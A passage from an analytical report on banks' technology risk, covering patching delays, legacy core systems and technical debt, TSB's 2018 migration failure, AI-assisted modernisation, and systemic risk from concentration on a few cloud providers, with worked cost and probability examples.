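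Part of the delay comes before a patch reaches the bank. Software makers and volunteer maintainers have their own backlogs, and CIS mentions two programmes for reporting flaws that closed because they received too many reports, including one for the widely used open-source tool cURL. Adrian and colleagues expect longer delays in poorer countries, where institutions rely more on small suppliers of custom software and have fewer staff to install patches.

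### Patching fast or testing first

Supervisors are pressing banks to patch faster, but testing takes up much of the time between a patch's release and its installation. According to the European Systemic Risk Board, a bank that patches rapidly puts the stability of its systems at risk, while one that assesses and tests first stays exposed to a known flaw. A faulty software update can cause an outage without any attacker, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024.

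In principle, a bank should skip further testing of a patch when the expected loss (probability times damage) from an attack during the test period exceeds the expected loss from the untested patch failing. Faster exploits make an attack during that period more likely, but installing untested patches remains just as risky, and a bank that rushes many of them will eventually install a bad one.

How quickly a bank should patch will differ between its systems. A web server that anyone on the internet can reach is easy to attack, and if a patch breaks it, the bank can often switch to another copy. The core banking system sits behind several other layers, so fewer attackers can reach it, but a failed patch could stop every payment the bank makes. Many cores are also old, which makes them slower to test. It could therefore be right to patch the web server within a day and the core only after a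 full test, though until then the core would be exposed to anyone who got past the outer layers.

Planned downtime could ease the choice a little. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the Institute of International Finance, a trade association for financial firms, wants banks to patch outside the usual maintenance windows and people to accept the resulting interruptions as responsible practice. Banks would benefit from this leniency, but the argument is sound, because an hour's announced closure at midday is less harmful than an intrusion. However, planned downtime doesn't address the risk of faulty patches, and payment systems that run around the clock have no convenient time to close.

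A bank faces the same dilemma once an attacker is inside. The Board notes that the bank must either give the intruder more time or let an automated response cut off systems immediately, which could interrupt working services.

### Protecting a system before it has a patch

The exposure window can overstate the danger because staff can protect a vulnerable machine before they patch it. While they test the patch, they can take the machine off the internet, switch off the faulty feature, block the kind of traffic the exploit needs, or restrict access to a few accounts. Security specialists call these measures compensating controls. As a more permanent measure, Adrian and colleagues recommend that a bank divide its network into segments so that a break-in at one point doesn't give access to the rest.

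This is probably the best reply to the bleaker forecasts, and the effect of ordinary defences in ExploitGym supports it. But the controls work best when they are in place before an attack. Adrian and colleagues cite a CrowdStrike estimate that attackers in 2025 needed an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another, which leaves little time for a person to read an alert and start isolating systems. Some systems also can't be isolated for long. If a bank disconnects its payment gateway to protect it from attackers, customers lose access to payments, much as they might have in an attack.

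Another reply is that attackers never use most flaws. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited ones in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of all those published in that time. The number published rose by 45 percent from the previous half-year, while the number exploited rose by 10 percent. Attackers had used 14 (1.3 percent) of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, so these were no more likely to be exploited than the rest. VulnCheck concludes that the danger has been overhyped relative to the evidence so far.

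That seems fair for the first half of 2026, but it is less reassuring about what comes next. Exploitation often comes to light months or years after publication, and the figures stop in June, before the rise in attacks that British and Japanese authorities reported in the autumn. Attackers also used to save their scarce expertise for the most profitable targets. If exploits become easy to develop, attackers may start using flaws that were previously not worth the effort.

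Still, because attackers exploit few flaws, a bank with a backlog can reduce its risk a lot by patching the right ones first. CISA (2026), a June order to US federal agencies, applies this idea. It tells them to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the others, based on whether attackers already use the flaw, whether the machine is exposed to the public, whether an attack can be automated and how much damage it would do. The shortest deadline is three days. In some cases agencies must also check whether someone broke in before they installed the patch, because patching doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. The order doesn't bind banks, though CISA recommends the approach to everyone.

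## Old bank systems and technical debt

Some of a bank's software takes far longer than two weeks to patch, and some no longer gets patches. Much of the difficulty is in the bank's oldest systems, where decades of postponed repairs and quick fixes have made every change slow and risky. Programmers call the future cost and risk of such shortcuts technical debt. A shortcut may let the bank launch a product on time, but each later change then takes more work, which is like interest on a loan.

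### How the layers build up

Many large banks keep their core ledger on a mainframe, often in software written in COBOL, a programming language that dates from 1959. The early ledgers worked in batches. The bank collected the day's transactions in a file, and after closing time it ran a series of programs to post the transactions, calculate interest and produce statements. Many banks still do this every night. Each program needs the results of the one before, and the run has to finish before morning.

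Batch processing doesn't suit a customer who checks her balance at 11 p.m. Banks typically added a provisional balance rather than rewriting the ledger. This balance changes during the day, and the overnight run replaces it with the official one. This works, but the bank then has two figures for each account and needs more programs to reconcile them.

A bank that buys another gets a second ledger with its own account numbers and product rules. Suppose that combining the two ledgers would take three years, while writing a program to translate between them would take three months. The translation program is the obvious choice in the short term, but programmers then have to update both ledgers whenever tax law or fraud checks change, and test the translation program as well.

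Banks added web and mobile services last, on top of their older systems. Figures in *Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) imply that a typical large euro area bank had about 780 IT systems in 2019–21 and about 1,860 in 2023–24, though better counting may explain some of the increase. If each of those 1,860 systems exchanged data with only four others, the bank would have to track more than 3,700 connections.

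An old system isn't necessarily insecure. IBM still makes and supports mainframes, and a COBOL program that has run for forty years has had many of its errors fixed. A server operating system from 2012 may be less secure, because its maker no longer issues patches. Specialists call such a product "end-of-life", and supervisors usually count end-of-life systems rather than old ones.

### From a new flaw to an old system

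Attackers can seldom reach a bank's old ledger directly from the internet, but they can reach the newer systems that send it instructions. When a customer makes a payment, the middleware that connects these systems to the ledger logs in under its own account. The ledger confirms that the request came from the middleware but may not check that the customer asked for the payment, because it dates from a time when only staff at terminals inside the bank could send it instructions.

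An attacker can therefore misuse the core without finding any flaw in it. They can exploit a new vulnerability in the web server, find the password that the server uses to reach the middleware, and send correctly formatted payment instructions, which the core processes like any others. The European Systemic Risk Board notes that legacy systems are hard to secure because their designers often didn't have security in mind. Adrian and colleagues add that in the vast majority of attacks CrowdStrike detected, the intruders used no malicious software and moved through authorised pathways and trusted systems.

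According to a 2018 report by staff of the US House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, attackers breached the credit bureau Equifax in 2017 through its portal for disputing credit records, a system first built in the 1970s. The portal used Apache Struts, web software with a known flaw for which a patch had been available for two months. The attackers found a file of unencrypted passwords there, which gave them access to 48 unrelated databases. They took data on about 148 million people.

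A bank can block much of this route without changing the old code. It can limit the amounts and accounts the middleware can handle, require separate proof that the customer approved a payment, and divide its network so that the web server can't reach most other machines. But banks don't do this reliably. In the ECB's *IT and cybersecurity risks* (2024), which draws on data from the largest euro area banks, network segmentation and patch management are among the controls where banks rated their own compliance lowest.

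### Why repairs take so long

Vendors no longer patch end-of-life products, so any new flaw stays open until the bank retires the system or shields it. The ECB's *IT and cyber risk* has the best public figures on how common this is. In 2022, end-of-life systems made up an average of 12 percent of those supporting critical activities, down from 17 percent the year before. Yet 88 percent of banks still depended on at least one, five percentage points more than in 2021. An attacker needs only one such system, and although banks had apparently retired many, few had retired them all.

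Those figures are four years old and are mostly self-reported by banks. Abidi and colleagues had data up to 2024, which show banks starting more projects to deal with end-of-life systems and spending more on them, but the number of systems is confidential. An update will take a while because in July 2026 Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, postponed the next annual questionnaire from September to February 2027 so that banks could concentrate on their defences (Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). In Britain, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, told boards in May to consider the heightened risk from systems without vendor support when they decide on spending, according to RegTech Analyst's *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules*.

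Even when a patch is possible, missing documentation slows the diagnosis. The people who wrote a module in the 1980s have often retired, and the code is the only record of what it does. A strange line may be a mistake, or it may handle a type of mortgage that the bank sold for two years in 1987 and still has on its books. Banks keep adding to this problem, as ECB inspectors found changes that went live with inadequate documentation, testing and approval.

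Few young programmers learn COBOL, so staff who can make the repair are scarce. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2019 that several of the ten critical federal systems it examined combined outdated languages such as COBOL with unsupported components and known security flaws. Figures for banks are less specific. Abidi and colleagues found that large euro area banks had 6.6 percent of their IT jobs vacant on average in 2023–24, slightly less than before, although one report in ten was above 14.5 percent. The shortage isn't a general crisis, but a bank could fill nearly all its IT jobs and still have only two people who understand its ledger.

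Hidden dependencies make even small repairs risky. A patch that changes how one program writes dates could break a monthly report at a subsidiary that nobody remembered was using the program's files. In the 2022 data, 45 percent of banks reported at least one gap in IT asset management, which means keeping a record of their systems. A year later, the ECB observed that few of the affected banks had fixed such weaknesses in three years. AI may help uncover these dependencies. In a September 2026 FCA review of how firms were preparing for frontier AI, several told the regulator that models had revealed links between flaws and systems that ordinary scans had missed.

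Staff also have little time to work on the core system. If the overnight batch runs from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. and everything has to be ready by 6, they have two hours to install a change, check it and, if necessary, reverse it. A change that takes three hours has to wait for a weekend, when other teams want the same slot.

Banks have to test changes to old systems before they go live. Some code runs only at the end of a month or a tax year, so testers have to simulate those dates as well as ordinary days. Finding flaws faster adds more fixes to the testing queue. Firms told the FCA that experts rejected many of the flaws AI models reported, but that the genuine ones could still put considerable pressure on engineers and on the procedures for approving changes. The FCA's review gives no figures and doesn't single out legacy systems, but delays will presumably be worst where testing takes longest.

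### Outages that banks cause themselves

Banks have good reason to be careful with IT changes, which were by far the main cause of downtime at large euro area banks in 2023, according to the ECB. The IMF's *Cyber Risk and Financial Stability* (2025) attributes technology outages mainly to weak controls over new systems and over changes to existing ones, and partly to hardware failures. European financial institutions recorded 3,383 major IT incidents in 2025, of which only about 10 percent involved cybersecurity (Solutions Magazine, *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%*, 2026).

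In Britain, nine large banks and building societies told Parliament's Treasury Committee that they had at least 158 IT failures between January 2023 and February 2025. The failures lasted at least 803 hours in total, or about five hours each (Cyprus Mail's *Britain's top banks clocked up 33 days worth of IT glitches* (2025)). The two most common causes were problems at outside suppliers and planned upgrades or changes, according to ICAEW, the accountants' professional body. GRIP's *Major UK banks had 803 hours of outages* attributes 33 of 151 outages to suppliers. The totals leave out a failure at Barclays that began on 31 January 2025, during which 56 percent of online payments failed. Barclays expected to pay £5 million to £7.5 million in compensation (FIN's *Bank IT outages of over 800 hours in 2 years* (2025)).

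None of these counts shows how many of the failing systems were old, and a careless change can break a new system too. An earlier FCA review, *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), found that firms with less legacy technology had a higher share of successful changes. This correlation does not prove that legacy technology makes changes fail, since a well-run firm may be better at both modernising and testing.

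If changes to old systems do fail more often, technical debt leads to more technical debt. Managers postpone a risky update, the system falls several versions behind, and the eventual update is larger and riskier than the one they avoided. For years, postponing updates could be a reasonable gamble because an outage from the update was more likely than an attack on the outdated system, but the gamble gets worse as attackers get faster.

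Abidi and colleagues found that large euro area banks also took 48 percent longer on average to recover from incidents in 2023–24 than in 2019–21. They link the increase to more sophisticated threats, but more complicated systems could also explain it. Recovery times vary so much that a few banks may account for most of the increase.

### Does obscurity protect old systems?

Old systems seem harder to attack because few criminals know COBOL and nobody can download a particular bank's ledger program to practise on. A bank with weak outer defences might hope that an intruder who reaches the mainframe won't know what to do there.

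Adrian and colleagues write that advanced models can find and exploit flaws in legacy or specialised code, including code in languages that human attackers find less accessible. They also count AI's more limited effectiveness against bespoke systems, which a firm builds for its own use, as a mitigating factor. The two statements are compatible. Manuals and sample programs for COBOL are public, so a model can learn the language, but it can't learn a bank's private program this way. An attacker who can't see the code has to probe the live system, where each failed attempt could set off an alarm.

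That protection ends when somebody steals the code. Banks often keep copies on the ordinary servers where programmers work, and these may be easier to break into than the mainframe. Banks now use AI models to explain their old programs, and a thief could use them to understand a stolen copy.

Direct tests would show how much obscurity protects mainframes, but ExploitGym and AISI's ranges don't cover them. In 2024 the start-up Bloop translated a standard set of programming exercises into COBOL, and GPT-4 solved only about a tenth of them. This is weak evidence now, because GPT-4 is several generations old and the exercises tested writing new code rather than finding flaws in existing code.

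People can break into mainframes without AI. In 2012 the IT company Logica discovered that intruders had got into mainframes it ran in Sweden, partly by using previously unreported flaws in IBM software. The intruders evidently had the patience to learn an unfamiliar system, and attackers might need less of it with a capable model's help.

The obscurity of old code probably still delays attackers, which helps if the bank is monitoring for intrusions. But it doesn't help against an intruder who sends ordinary payment instructions through the middleware and never needs to read COBOL. Code that outsiders can't understand is also often hard for the bank's own staff to repair.

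### TSB's failed migration

Replacing an old system would remove its flaws, but the replacement can fail badly. The British bank TSB, once part of Lloyds Banking Group, was still paying to use Lloyds's systems when the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015. Sabadell planned to move TSB to a new version of its own platform, which its IT subsidiary SABIS would build and run.

TSB moved the records of its 5.2 million customers to a new platform over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived, but the platform did not work properly. Up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts, some customers saw other people's accounts, and criminals used the confusion to commit fraud. TSB did not return to normal until December.

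The law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for TSB's board, reported in 2019 that TSB had chosen to move almost everything at once instead of in stages. TSB had also fixed the end date before working out how long the job would take, and when the work fell behind, it let testing phases overlap. The platform used two data centres, but the team had load-tested only one. The board had accepted assurances that SABIS was ready without examining them closely enough.

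The failure cost TSB £330 million in 2018, and about 80,000 customers moved to other banks. In 2022 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of British banks, fined TSB £48.65 million. The cost and fines together came to over £70 per TSB customer. The Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620.

Better planning and more testing would have prevented much of the damage in this case, and few banks have to leave a rival's systems under an expensive contract, so it doesn't show that replacement is hopeless. But it does give executives a reason to delay, because attempting a replacement can lead to a personal fine, while leaving the old system to a successor usually carries no penalty.

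### Converting old code with AI

AI could make replacing old systems cheaper. Morgan Stanley built a tool on OpenAI's models that turns old code into plain-English descriptions, which programmers use to write a modern version. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that the tool had processed nine million lines of code since January and, by the bank's own estimate, saved 280,000 hours of work. The tool could also translate code directly, but the bank found that the result didn't always make good use of the new language. The hours saved are weak evidence of whether the new programs are safer.

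Expectations rose further in February 2026, when Anthropic said that its programming tool Claude Code could cut the time needed to modernise COBOL systems from years to quarters. IBM's shares fell by about 13 percent that day. The fall suggests that investors took the claim seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone has completed a migration with the tool.

These tools help with some causes of slow repair more than others. A model can write the missing documentation, partly make up for the shortage of COBOL programmers and trace which programs use a given file. It helps less with testing and the switch to the new system. The new program has to match the old one's results in every case, including unusual ones. If the two round daily interest differently by a tenth of a penny on each account, a bank with ten million accounts will have an error of £10,000 a day. Banks usually have to run both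 versions side by side for months to find such differences.

The firms in the FCA's review faced the same limit when they used AI to search for flaws, because people still had to check the results and change live systems. Even perfect translation of code would not have fixed any of the mistakes that Slaughter and May described in TSB's case. Many replacements also move a system into a rented data centre, which exchanges an old dependency for a new one.

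### Isolating, patching or replacing one module

Buch's letter asks banks to replace or update legacy systems, or to protect them with additional controls where replacement isn't feasible. A simplified case shows how a bank might choose. Suppose it has an old module that prepares outgoing payments and contains a serious flaw. All the figures are hypothetical:

- **Leaving it alone.** The chance of a successful attack is 5 percent a year, and an attack would cost £40 million, so the expected loss is £2 million a year. The module also costs £0.8 million a year more to maintain than a modern one.
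- **Isolating it.** New network barriers and limits on payments cost £0.5 million at the start and £0.1 million a year. They work almost immediately and reduce the chance of an attack to 2 percent a year.
- **Patching it.** Writing and testing the patch takes six months and costs £0.5 million. There is a 5 percent chance that it causes an outage costing £10 million. Afterwards the chance of an attack is 3 percent a year, because the module has other flaws.
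- **Replacing it.** This takes two years and costs £6 million, with a 10 percent chance of a failed migration costing £20 million. Afterwards the chance of an attack is 0.5 percent a year and the extra maintenance cost disappears.

Isolation, for example, costs £5.6 million over three years: £0.8 million for the controls, £2.4 million in expected attack losses and £2.4 million in extra maintenance. The table shows the total for each choice, without discounting future costs.

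| Choice | Expected cost over 3 years (£ million) | Expected cost over 10 years (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 8.4 | 28.0 |
| Isolate | 5.6 | 17.5 |
| Patch | 7.4 | 21.4 |
| Replace | 13.8 | 15.2 |
| Isolate at once, then replace | 12.1 | 13.5 |

Isolation alone is the cheapest option over three years, but over ten the bank does best to isolate the module at once and replace it behind the new barriers. It shouldn't leave the module exposed during the replacement, since two years of isolation cost only £0.7 million and prevent £2.4 million of expected losses. Patching looks poor here because testing takes six months and other flaws remain. If staff could test the patch in a week and it removed most of the danger, patching could easily be better than isolation, though a patch may not be available for an end-of-life product.

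Whether replacement is worthwhile depends on how many years ahead the bank plans. With these figures, isolating the old system and then replacing it becomes cheaper than isolation alone only after about seven years, which is longer than many executives stay in their jobs. If AI doubled the probability of each attack, the break-even point would come after just under six years. If the chance of a failed migration were 30 percent instead of 10 percent, it would come after ten years.

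The bank's calculation also leaves out losses outside the bank. Abidi and colleagues argue that banks invest too little in cybersecurity because some of the benefit goes to the rest of the financial system. If an attack on this module cost other banks another £40 million, replacement would pay for itself in just under six years for the system as a whole, but the bank paying for it would still wait seven.

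## Dependence on a few cloud providers

A bank that replaces an old system often runs the new one in a data centre owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google. The bank no longer has to maintain the machines, but it relies on the same buildings and control software as thousands of other companies, including rival banks. This can make each bank's systems less likely to fail while making it more likely that many banks' systems fail on the same day.

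### What banks rent and who secures it

The simplest thing a bank can rent is a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a separate computer although it shares a physical one with other customers. A bank can also rent a managed service, such as a database that the provider installs and updates, or a complete application, such as email. The type of service determines how the bank and the provider divide security work, an arrangement providers call "shared responsibility".

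| Task | Virtual machine | Managed database | Complete application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Patching the software that keeps customers apart | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Patching the operating system | Bank | Provider | Provider |
| Patching the bank's own programs | Bank | Bank | None to patch |
| Deciding who can see and change which data | Bank | Bank | Bank |

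Mistakes in the last row can be costly. In 2019 an intruder got through a firewall that Capital One had misconfigured on AWS and copied data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. AWS's systems had worked as designed, although two US senators argued that the design made the theft easier. A US bank regulator fined Capital One $80 million.

British banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for a supplier's failure, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. But banks can't easily inspect the provider's operations. In a survey Wraight describes, 24 percent of British financial firms reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they got from outside companies, compared with 77 percent for systems they had built themselves. Most relied on contracts and the vendor's assurances. Those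 figures concern AI systems, but banks probably know no more about the inner workings of a cloud provider.

### Regions, zones and control software

Providers group their data centres into regions, such as London or Northern Virginia. A region usually contains at least three availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. A bank that runs copies of its app in two zones can keep serving customers if a fire closes one zone.

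Some of a cloud provider's software serves a whole region or even the whole world. One example is the identity service, which checks who is making a request and what they may do. If it fails, healthy machines may reject legitimate requests. Another is the control plane, which starts machines, changes their settings and directs traffic to them. If it fails, machines that are already running usually keep running, but a bank can't start new ones.

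Physical faults therefore tend to stay within one zone, while a software fault can spread wherever the same software or settings are in use. Extra zones would not have helped in two 2025 outages that the law firm Katten describes. In June, a bug in Google Cloud's Service Control system caused authentication to fail around the world. In the autumn, Microsoft caused widespread disruption with a faulty configuration change to Azure Front Door, which directs internet traffic to customers' services.

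### The AWS outage of October 2025

A larger outage began in AWS's Northern Virginia region at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted about 14 and a half hours. In Britain, it ran from before 8 a.m. until after 10 p.m. on Monday, 20 October.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a timing error. DynamoDB is a database service that many customers and many of AWS's other services use. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. One AWS program writes plans that list the current addresses, and three independent copies of another program put the plans into effect. That night they got in each other's way:

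1. One copy was running unusually slowly while it applied an old plan.
2. Another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting outdated ones.
3. The slow copy overwrote the new plan with the old one. It had checked that its plan was up to date, but only at the start.
4. The other copy then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and left DynamoDB with no addresses at all.

AWS ran three copies of the automation so that the failure of one would not matter, but the fault arose from the way the copies interacted. The automation couldn't fix the damage, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

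AWS engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and it failed under the load of re-registering them all at once. AWS had no established procedure for this. Customers had trouble starting new machines until almost 2 p.m., so most of the outage came after engineers had fixed the original fault.

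Virtual machines that were already running were unaffected, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies. But the failure also affected other regions, where some customers couldn't sign in to AWS's management website for about an hour and a half. Customers who used one common type of login couldn't run queries in Redshift, a data analysis service, anywhere in the world, because Redshift looked up those users in Virginia.

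The outage locked customers of Lloyds and Bank of Scotland out of online banking, and the crypto exchange Coinbase suspended trading, according to the technology company Cognetryx. Users of the trading app Robinhood couldn't place orders. The two British banks lost service because of a fault in Virginia, so they or one of their suppliers must have depended on that region.

### Outages in November 2026

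Microsoft's email and chat services failed on 12 November 2026. Microsoft (2026) blames a hidden defect in the servers that connect users to their mailboxes. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had moved traffic from its Teams chat service onto the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says the servers would normally have handled this load, but the defect made them stop responding. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, describes a "cascading failure" and reports that Microsoft had encountered the bug before. Bank staff use email and chat to coordinate their response when other systems fail, although banks don't settle payments by email.

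Four days later, customers of Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank reported trouble with their accounts. *Major banks go down in America's everything-is-broken era* (Rahmanan, 2026) reports that authorities had found no common cause linking the bank problems to Microsoft's outage, though they looked like a failure at a shared provider. Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, later blamed recent glitches on cybersecurity patches that banks were installing in real time because of AI, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026). If he is right, several banks can have outages at about the same time without sharing a provider, because they are all rushing to patch.

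### War damage in the Gulf

Availability zones protect customers only if disasters hit one zone at a time. In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third facility, in Bahrain, damaged equipment there, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Nation Thailand reported that on 3 March two of the three zones in the Emirates were significantly impaired, while the third zone was working normally apart from indirect effects on some services.

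Four banks in the Emirates had problems with phone or digital banking that week. The National (2026) said at the time that it was unclear whether the AWS damage was responsible, but Kahn (2026) later reported that the attacks had caused outages in banking and payments. One of the four, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB), lost its mobile app and contact centre for about 48 hours. Its branches, cash machines, cards and web banking kept working throughout, according to ADCB (2026).

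Gulf countries usually require banks to keep customer data within their borders, which limits the use of backup regions abroad. The Emirates' central bank temporarily relaxed this rule after the strikes, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). But moving data takes time, and a bank can't copy data from a machine that no longer works. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, as Capacity reported in *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026).

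In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirates zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. Data kept only in Bahrain were also lost, because the damage there covered several zones and exceeded what AWS's multi-zone services are designed to withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). A customer that had followed the usual advice and spread its data across zones in Bahrain could still have lost all of it.

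### How concentrated the market is

In October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of AI in British finance. The three largest providers accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three accounted for 73 percent of reported cloud providers. Concentration may not have risen by six points, because the category and the sample both changed. The newer survey had 196 respondents, of whom 105 answered in full. It covers only providers that firms use for AI, and it may count a small trial the same as a system that handles millions of payments.

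The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, should produce better data. It requires financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for outside technology services. Supervisors collect the registers every year and use them to identify critical providers, according to DNB's *DORA* (2026), a notice from the Dutch central bank. In November 2025 they named 19, including the three largest cloud companies, according to the security company Risk Ledger. The list left out several suppliers with high market shares in cross-border payments, trading and the processing of completed trades, according to A-Team Insight. Britain has since put AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle under direct oversight.

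The ECB found from registers of outsourcing contracts that, at the end of 2023, the largest banks it supervises spent more than 30 percent of their outsourcing budgets with ten providers, most of them based outside the EU. Mitratech's *What the First DORA Incident Report Establishes About Concentration Risk* cites this figure alongside the first EU-wide count of incidents under DORA, in which outside suppliers were the source of 29 percent of major technology incidents in 2025. One failure at a shared supplier can produce reports from dozens of banks, so the share of separate failures that began at suppliers was probably lower. The repeated reports are still useful for assessing systemic risk because they show that one fault reached many banks.

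Foreign ownership of cloud providers also creates a political risk. The German supervisor BaFin speaks of a "twofold" concentration, in few companies and in few countries. Dutch supervisors worry that governments could exploit Europe's dependence on a handful of American providers, according to Houthoff's *AFM and DNB publish report on digital dependence in the financial sector*. If a government ordered a provider to stop serving European customers, many banks could lose the same service at once without any technical fault or cyberattack.

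Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all suppliers:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

When market shares are measured in percent, the index ranges from near zero for a market with many tiny suppliers to 10,000 for a monopoly. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

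Suppose the three largest cloud providers have 50, 20 and 9 percent of the market, for a total of 79 percent, the British figure, and seven small providers have 3 percent each. The HHI is 2,500 + 400 + 81 + 63 = 3,044. If the top three had equal shares, it would be about 2,140. Both markets are highly concentrated, but the failure of the largest provider would affect half of the relationships in the first and about a quarter in the second.

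A Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) based on banks' own contracts leaves out dependence through their suppliers. If 100 banks buy their core systems from five companies, with 20 banks each, the HHI for core systems is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If four of those companies run their software on one cloud and the fifth uses another, 80 banks depend on the first cloud and 20 on the second. The HHI for clouds is 80² + 20² = 6,800, even though none of the banks has a contract with either cloud provider.

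The DORA registers may not solve this problem. The European Systemic Risk Board warns that they might not fully capture suppliers further down the chain, and some firms don't have to keep a register. Adrian and colleagues find that authorities have few standard measures of critical dependencies. The HHI also treats all contracts of the same size alike, even though a bank might replace one supplier in a day but need two years to replace another.

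### One hundred banks and one provider

A simplified example shows how sharing a provider can reduce failures and increase systemic risk at the same time. Suppose 100 banks run their own systems, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a failure that stops it for a day. If the failures are independent, one bank fails per year on average. The chance that k banks fail in a given year is

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

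where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks out of 100. Adding this up for ten banks or more gives about 0.000000076, or one in 13 million. The chance that ten fail on the same day is far smaller still.

Now suppose that all 100 banks move to one provider, which has a 0.2 percent chance per year of failing completely. Each bank is one-fifth as likely to fail as before, and the expected number of bank failures drops from 1 to 0.2 per year. But whenever the provider fails, all 100 banks stop at the same time.

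Which arrangement is better depends on how the harm grows with the number of banks that fail. If 100 failures on one day do exactly 100 times as much harm as one, the shared provider is five times better. But when many banks fail together, customers can't turn to another bank and missed payments accumulate. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the expected harm is about 2 units a year with separate systems and 20 with the shared provider, which makes the shared provider ten times worse. Nobody knows how harm actually grows with the number of failures, and it surely also depends on which banks fail and for how long.

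The example also assumes that the provider either works everywhere or fails everywhere, but most real failures are partial. Suppose the provider has five regions with 20 banks in each. Each year, every region has a 0.18 percent chance of failing alone, and all five have a 0.02 percent chance of failing together. A single bank's annual risk is still about 0.2 percent.

| Arrangement | Expected bank failures per year | Chance that 10 or more fail | Chance that all 100 fail |
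|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems | 1 | 1 in 13 million | Practically zero |
| One provider, all or nothing | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One provider, five regions | 0.2 | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| Five regions, and 15 of the 20 banks in each can switch to another | 0.065 | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Dividing the cloud into five regions makes a failure of all 100 banks ten times less likely. But a failure of 20 banks becomes more common than a failure of all 100 was before, because any of the five regions can fail. The chance of a large joint failure falls sharply only when most banks can switch to another region, and even then switching doesn't help if a fault affects every region.

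The 0.2 percent is an assumption, and past incidents don't provide a reliable estimate to replace it. AWS lists 18 major incidents between April 2011 and October 2025, and 17 of the titles name a single region. Eleven of them concern the region in or around Northern Virginia. None was a total failure of AWS, but that is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the true chance of a total failure were 5 percent a year, AWS would have had a roughly even chance of going 14 years without one.

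The assumption that separate banks fail independently also understates their risk. Banks with their own data centres often use the same operating systems and security programs, so the real chance that ten of them fail together is well above one in 13 million.

### When an attacker gets inside a provider

After most outages the data are intact, and service resumes once engineers fix the fault. But an attacker inside a provider could copy, alter or delete customers' data, perhaps after months of preparation. Copies in other zones offer little protection, because the provider's software soon copies every change to them, including false account balances. To recover, a bank would need an older copy that the attacker couldn't reach, and would have to work out which later transactions were genuine.

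An accident in May 2024 gave some idea of what happens when a financial institution's cloud systems are deleted. A configuration mistake led Google Cloud to delete the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, including the duplicate the fund kept in a second location. More than half a million members lost access to their accounts for about a week. UniSuper had backups with another provider, which helped it recover.

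There is much less evidence of malicious compromise than of outages. In the best-documented case, in 2023, a group that Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret code that the company's identity service uses to confirm who users are. The group forged logins and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department, whose staff noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and still didn't know how the group had got the key.

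In 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a security researcher, found a flaw in Microsoft's identity service that could have let him take control of almost any customer's user accounts. Microsoft fixed it within days and found no sign that anyone had abused it. As in the signing key case, the flaw was in a service shared by customers everywhere, so separating systems by region or zone would not have contained an attack.

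These cases show that attackers can get past the barriers between customers, but the 2023 intruders were spies trying to read email unnoticed. There is no public record of anyone using a large provider's control software to stop or corrupt many banks' systems at once. A capable AI model could make such an attack easier to develop, though none of the tests described earlier covers a provider's control software. ExploitGym comes closest, because many cloud machines run Linux, and a few of the models' exploits for the core of Linux worked even with standard defences on. But an attacker who used such an exploit on a rented virtual machine would usually control only that machine, and would need another flaw to reach other customers.

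The European Systemic Risk Board points out that if an attacker did find a way through, the damage would depend on the provider's market share. A large provider is therefore an attractive target for a hostile state, which can justify spending far more on attacking it than on any single bank.

### The case for large providers

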